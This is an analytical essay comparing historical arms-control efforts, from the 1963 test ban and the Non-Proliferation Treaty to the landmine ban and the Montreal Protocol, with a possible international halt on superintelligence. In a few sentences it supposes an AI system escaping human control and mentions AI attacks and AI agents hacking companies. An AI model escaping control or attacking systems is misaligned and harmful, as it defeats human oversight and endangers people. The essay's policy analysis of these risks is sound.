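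Historians differ on what finally led to the 1963 test ban treaty. Wittner, in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, emphasises Cousins, a founder of SANE, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and drafted part of the speech that revived the talks. The government documents that Burr and Montford collected also suggest a strategic motive. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and worried especially about China. His officials considered joint military action with Moscow against the Chinese programme. These accounts are compatible, since protest could have made a test ban politically attractive while fear of China gave Kennedy another reason to want one.

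The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out about two-thirds of all their nuclear tests after signing it, while France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere for years. Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* notes that popular pressure to end testing declined once fallout was no longer a major worry. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) examines this loss of interest. In 1959, 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1964 only 16% did. Wlezien's thermostat model would predict such a fall after a partial measure. Rules that stopped AI agents from hacking companies could similarly reduce public pressure while developers went on building more powerful models.

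### What non-nuclear states got for their signatures

Ireland asked the United Nations in 1958 to act against the spread of nuclear weapons. The superpowers later adopted the idea for their own reasons, including the Soviet Union's fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany. They needed other countries to promise never to build nuclear weapons, so those countries could ask for something in return.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, gave states without nuclear weapons a right to civil nuclear technology and a promise, with no deadline, that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament "in good faith". The world's stock of warheads grew from roughly 40,000 to about 70,000 by 1986 and has since fallen to around 12,000. According to St. Louis Public Radio (2013), India, Israel and Pakistan rejected the treaty, arguing that it did not limit the existing nuclear states.

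States without nuclear weapons insisted that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty last only 25 years unless members voted to extend it. In 1995 they agreed to make it permanent, and the nuclear powers promised to complete a ban on all nuclear tests. Negotiators finished that ban in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. By then the states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the original treaty lapse.

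The bargain still achieved a great deal. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, well below the number Kennedy feared. But the bargain restrained weaker states far more than the powers that already had the bomb, and weaker states would have less to offer in a similar bargain over superintelligence. Many countries could have built nuclear weapons, but few could soon build a frontier model, so a promise not to try is worth less to Washington or Beijing. That promise would be worth more if the United States and China had already stopped their own development, because any other developer could then undo their agreement.

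### Whether the freeze movement moved Reagan

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea spread quickly, as Wittner describes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Nearly a million people marched in New York in June 1982. That autumn, freeze proposals won in nine of the ten states that voted on them, in referendums covering about a third of the American electorate. Polls found 72% support for a freeze. The votes on data centres in November 2026 were far more local than the freeze referendums.

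President Reagan's administration treated the nuclear freeze movement as a serious threat. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later said he had organised officials from several departments to campaign against it. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start it, although the FBI found no evidence that Moscow directed it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate defeated a similar one. Reagan won re-election the next year and never negotiated a freeze.

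Wittner nevertheless considers the movement a success. In April 1982, weeks after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner argues that popular pressure helped draw Reagan and his successor into the largest round of nuclear disarmament in history.

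Knopf argues that the antinuclear movement made Reagan's officials negotiate with the Soviets earlier and prepare their own proposals faster, but had little influence on what those proposals contained. The officials had wanted to complete a huge arms build-up before negotiating. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998), a statistical analysis of the Cold War, found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks. The effect is hard to isolate, because dangerous periods can both bring people onto the streets and give presidents reason to negotiate.

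Other historians give the movement less credit. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before 1982, and the major agreements came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, when the movement was already shrinking. Knopf's account fits these dates best. The movement helped start talks, but a breakthrough required a different Soviet leader.

Protesters may also have influenced Gorbachev, who met Western campaigners and said his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar movements. Evangelista concludes in *Unarmed Forces* that transnational activists sometimes played a crucial part in moderating Soviet policy by bringing information and ideas into a closed society. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, objects that disarmament activism is much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. This is a reasonable warning for campaigners who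 hope to restrain both the United States and China. Activists could persuade Gorbachev because he was willing to listen, and they had no part in choosing him.

Foreign publics also had some success through their own governments. Western Europeans were protesting against new American missiles that NATO planned to put in their countries. Wittner recounts in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* that their leaders pressed Washington in 1981 to resume talks on such missiles. The talks began that November. European governments had leverage because the United States needed sites for the missiles, but they used it only to obtain negotiations. Deployment went ahead in 1983 despite enormous demonstrations.

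An earlier dispute, over missile defence, more closely resembles the American fight over data centres. In 1967 the US government announced a system of nuclear-armed interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. Residents of cities such as Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected to having the interceptors near their homes, whatever they thought of arms control. President Nixon moved the planned sites to remote areas in 1969, and the Senate came within one vote of blocking the system. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences to two sites each. Local opposition helped to make the programme a national issue, but doubts about whether the interceptors would work also made them easier to give up.

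### Treaties without the great powers

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992. Official talks produced only modest limits because every state had to agree. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty. In *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, the campaign's coordinator says the treaty showed that small and middle powers could work with civil society to address humanitarian problems.

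Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) attributes the success of the campaign against landmines to campaigners documenting the civilian victims, comparing mines with weapons that people already condemned, and making governments justify keeping mines. Krause's *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (2014) emphasises more demanding conditions, including uncertainty about policy, ample resources and strategic partnerships. Moral pressure was also easier for governments to accept because mines had seldom been of much use in battle, according to a 1996 study by military experts for the Red Cross.

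The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban on anti-personnel mines. Even so, American forces have hardly used these mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 President Obama restricted their use to the Korean peninsula. President Trump lifted the restriction in 2020. President Biden restored it in 2022, then sent mines to Ukraine two years later. The ban may therefore have influenced American practice, but each president could decide how far to follow it. Russia has been less restrained, and Landmine Monitor (2025) lists it with Myanmar as an extensive user.

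Russia's invasion of Ukraine also led some members to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that no other humanitarian disarmament treaty has lost so many members. The speaker of Lithuania's parliament argued that the enemy "is not bound by any conventions" (TRT World, *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty*). A Polish lawmaker said Ukrainian mines had significantly delayed Russian forces early in the invasion (UNN, *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*). Finland now plans to acquire a million mines (Overton, 2026, *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*).

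Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the withdrawing country is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it would suspend its obligations until the war ended. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) calls the suspension unlawful.

All five departing countries border Russia, which is evidence that moral pressure is weakest where a weapon seems most useful. But Norway also borders Russia and has stayed, and the treaty still has 162 members. An agreement on superintelligence might be more fragile, because rivals would urgently need to follow a country that resumed a race for a decisive strategic advantage, whereas neighbours have no such need when a country resumes laying mines.

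Campaigners tried a similar approach to nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons began in 2007, and sympathetic governments then held conferences on what a nuclear war would do to people. In July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning the weapons, and it took effect in January 2021. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined.

According to Knopf, the treaty's supporters expected the nuclear powers to stay out and hoped to strengthen norms against nuclear weapons over time. He suggests that the conferences may have reduced the danger more than the treaty did, at least in the short run, by making officials think about the consequences. But more than five years after the treaty took effect, every nuclear-armed state still has its arsenal. The treaty imposes no trade penalties on these states, so they lose little by ignoring it.

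### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol penalised countries that did not join. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays and destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. From 1990 members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. Further rules restricted CFC exports to non-members and imports of their products containing CFCs. A country that stayed out could therefore lose a source of CFCs and customers for its refrigerators.

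The protocol also could not take effect until at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world CFC consumption had ratified it, so in practice the main users had to take part from the start. By contrast, Amadori and Alfour's proposed AI agreement could take effect without the United States or China.

Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with non-members were crucial, because as more countries joined, staying out became more damaging and factories had less reason to move to non-members. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler had disputed the protocol's importance in 1997. They found that many countries cut CFC emissions before the protocol required it, which suggests that those governments already wanted to make the cuts. The trade limits probably mattered more for later members such as South Korea, whose manufacturers depended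 on exports.

Poorer countries also had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 rich members created a fund to pay their additional costs of replacing CFCs. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. A coalition on AI that needed India could copy this arrangement, but it would have to compensate India for a far more valuable technology.

The Montreal Protocol is weaker evidence that other countries can force a great power to act, because the United States was among those demanding strict limits. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying would cost the country about $21 billion and prevent skin cancers and other harm worth about $3.6 trillion. The benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if the United States had acted alone, so cutting CFCs made sense whatever other countries did. Leaders who expect to gain from winning a race to superintelligence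 believe they have the opposite incentive.

### How superintelligence compares

The table rates each case, and superintelligence, on four features that made agreement easier or harder. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Case | Visible harm | Available substitute | Ease of verification | Military value given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | High: fallout and a dead fisherman | Underground tests | High, from outside the country | Low |
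| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Past bombings, fear of war | Civil nuclear power, allies' protection | Medium: inspectors can miss secret sites | High for non-nuclear states, little for nuclear powers |
| Nuclear freeze | Fear of war | Existing arsenals | Medium: satellites see missiles better than factories | Medium |
| Landmine ban | High: maimed civilians | Other weapons and barriers | Medium: use is visible, hidden stocks are not | Low for most, higher near Russia |
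| Nuclear weapons ban | Past bombings, fear of war | No equivalent | Low for the last hidden warheads | Very high |
| Montreal Protocol | Medium: a measured ozone hole, future cancers | Replacement chemicals | Fairly high: few producers | Very low |
| Superintelligence | Low so far | Existing AI for many civilian uses | Medium for large training runs, low for research | Potentially decisive |

Mines and explosives left over from wars killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to figures in Global Rift, and campaigners can photograph the survivors. Superintelligence has no victims yet, and the AI attacks of July 2026 did much less visible harm. The ozone case is more encouraging, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. However, scientists could already measure the hole growing, and governments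 had time to tighten the rules afterwards, which they might not have if an AI system escaped human control.

Good substitutes made several bans easier to accept. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could sell replacement chemicals. Similarly, hospitals could keep using today's AI if governments banned superintelligence, but existing AI could not provide a decisive strategic advantage to a government that wants one. Substitutes can also weaken a ban. The test ban still let countries test underground, which allowed the arms race to continue. Secret research could do the same for AI if an agreement covered only the models that companies release.

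Nuclear explosions can be detected from abroad, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity. A small team working on algorithms is harder to find. Imperfect checks may still be enough when a violation does limited harm. Smugglers sold CFCs throughout the 1990s, and the ozone layer began to recover anyway. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, also thought a test ban that the Soviets might evade was safer than no ban. This argument is weaker for superintelligence if a single successful violation could be catastrophic.

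The great powers gave up little military value in most of these cases. In the main exception, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1980s to destroy 2,692 missiles, though each kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. Leaders who think superintelligence would let them dominate their rivals would be giving up more if they agreed to a halt. But the sacrifice would be larger only if they could control the technology. Unlike a general who gives up landmines, a leader who believed that superintelligence would escape anyone's control would not expect to lose a usable weapon.
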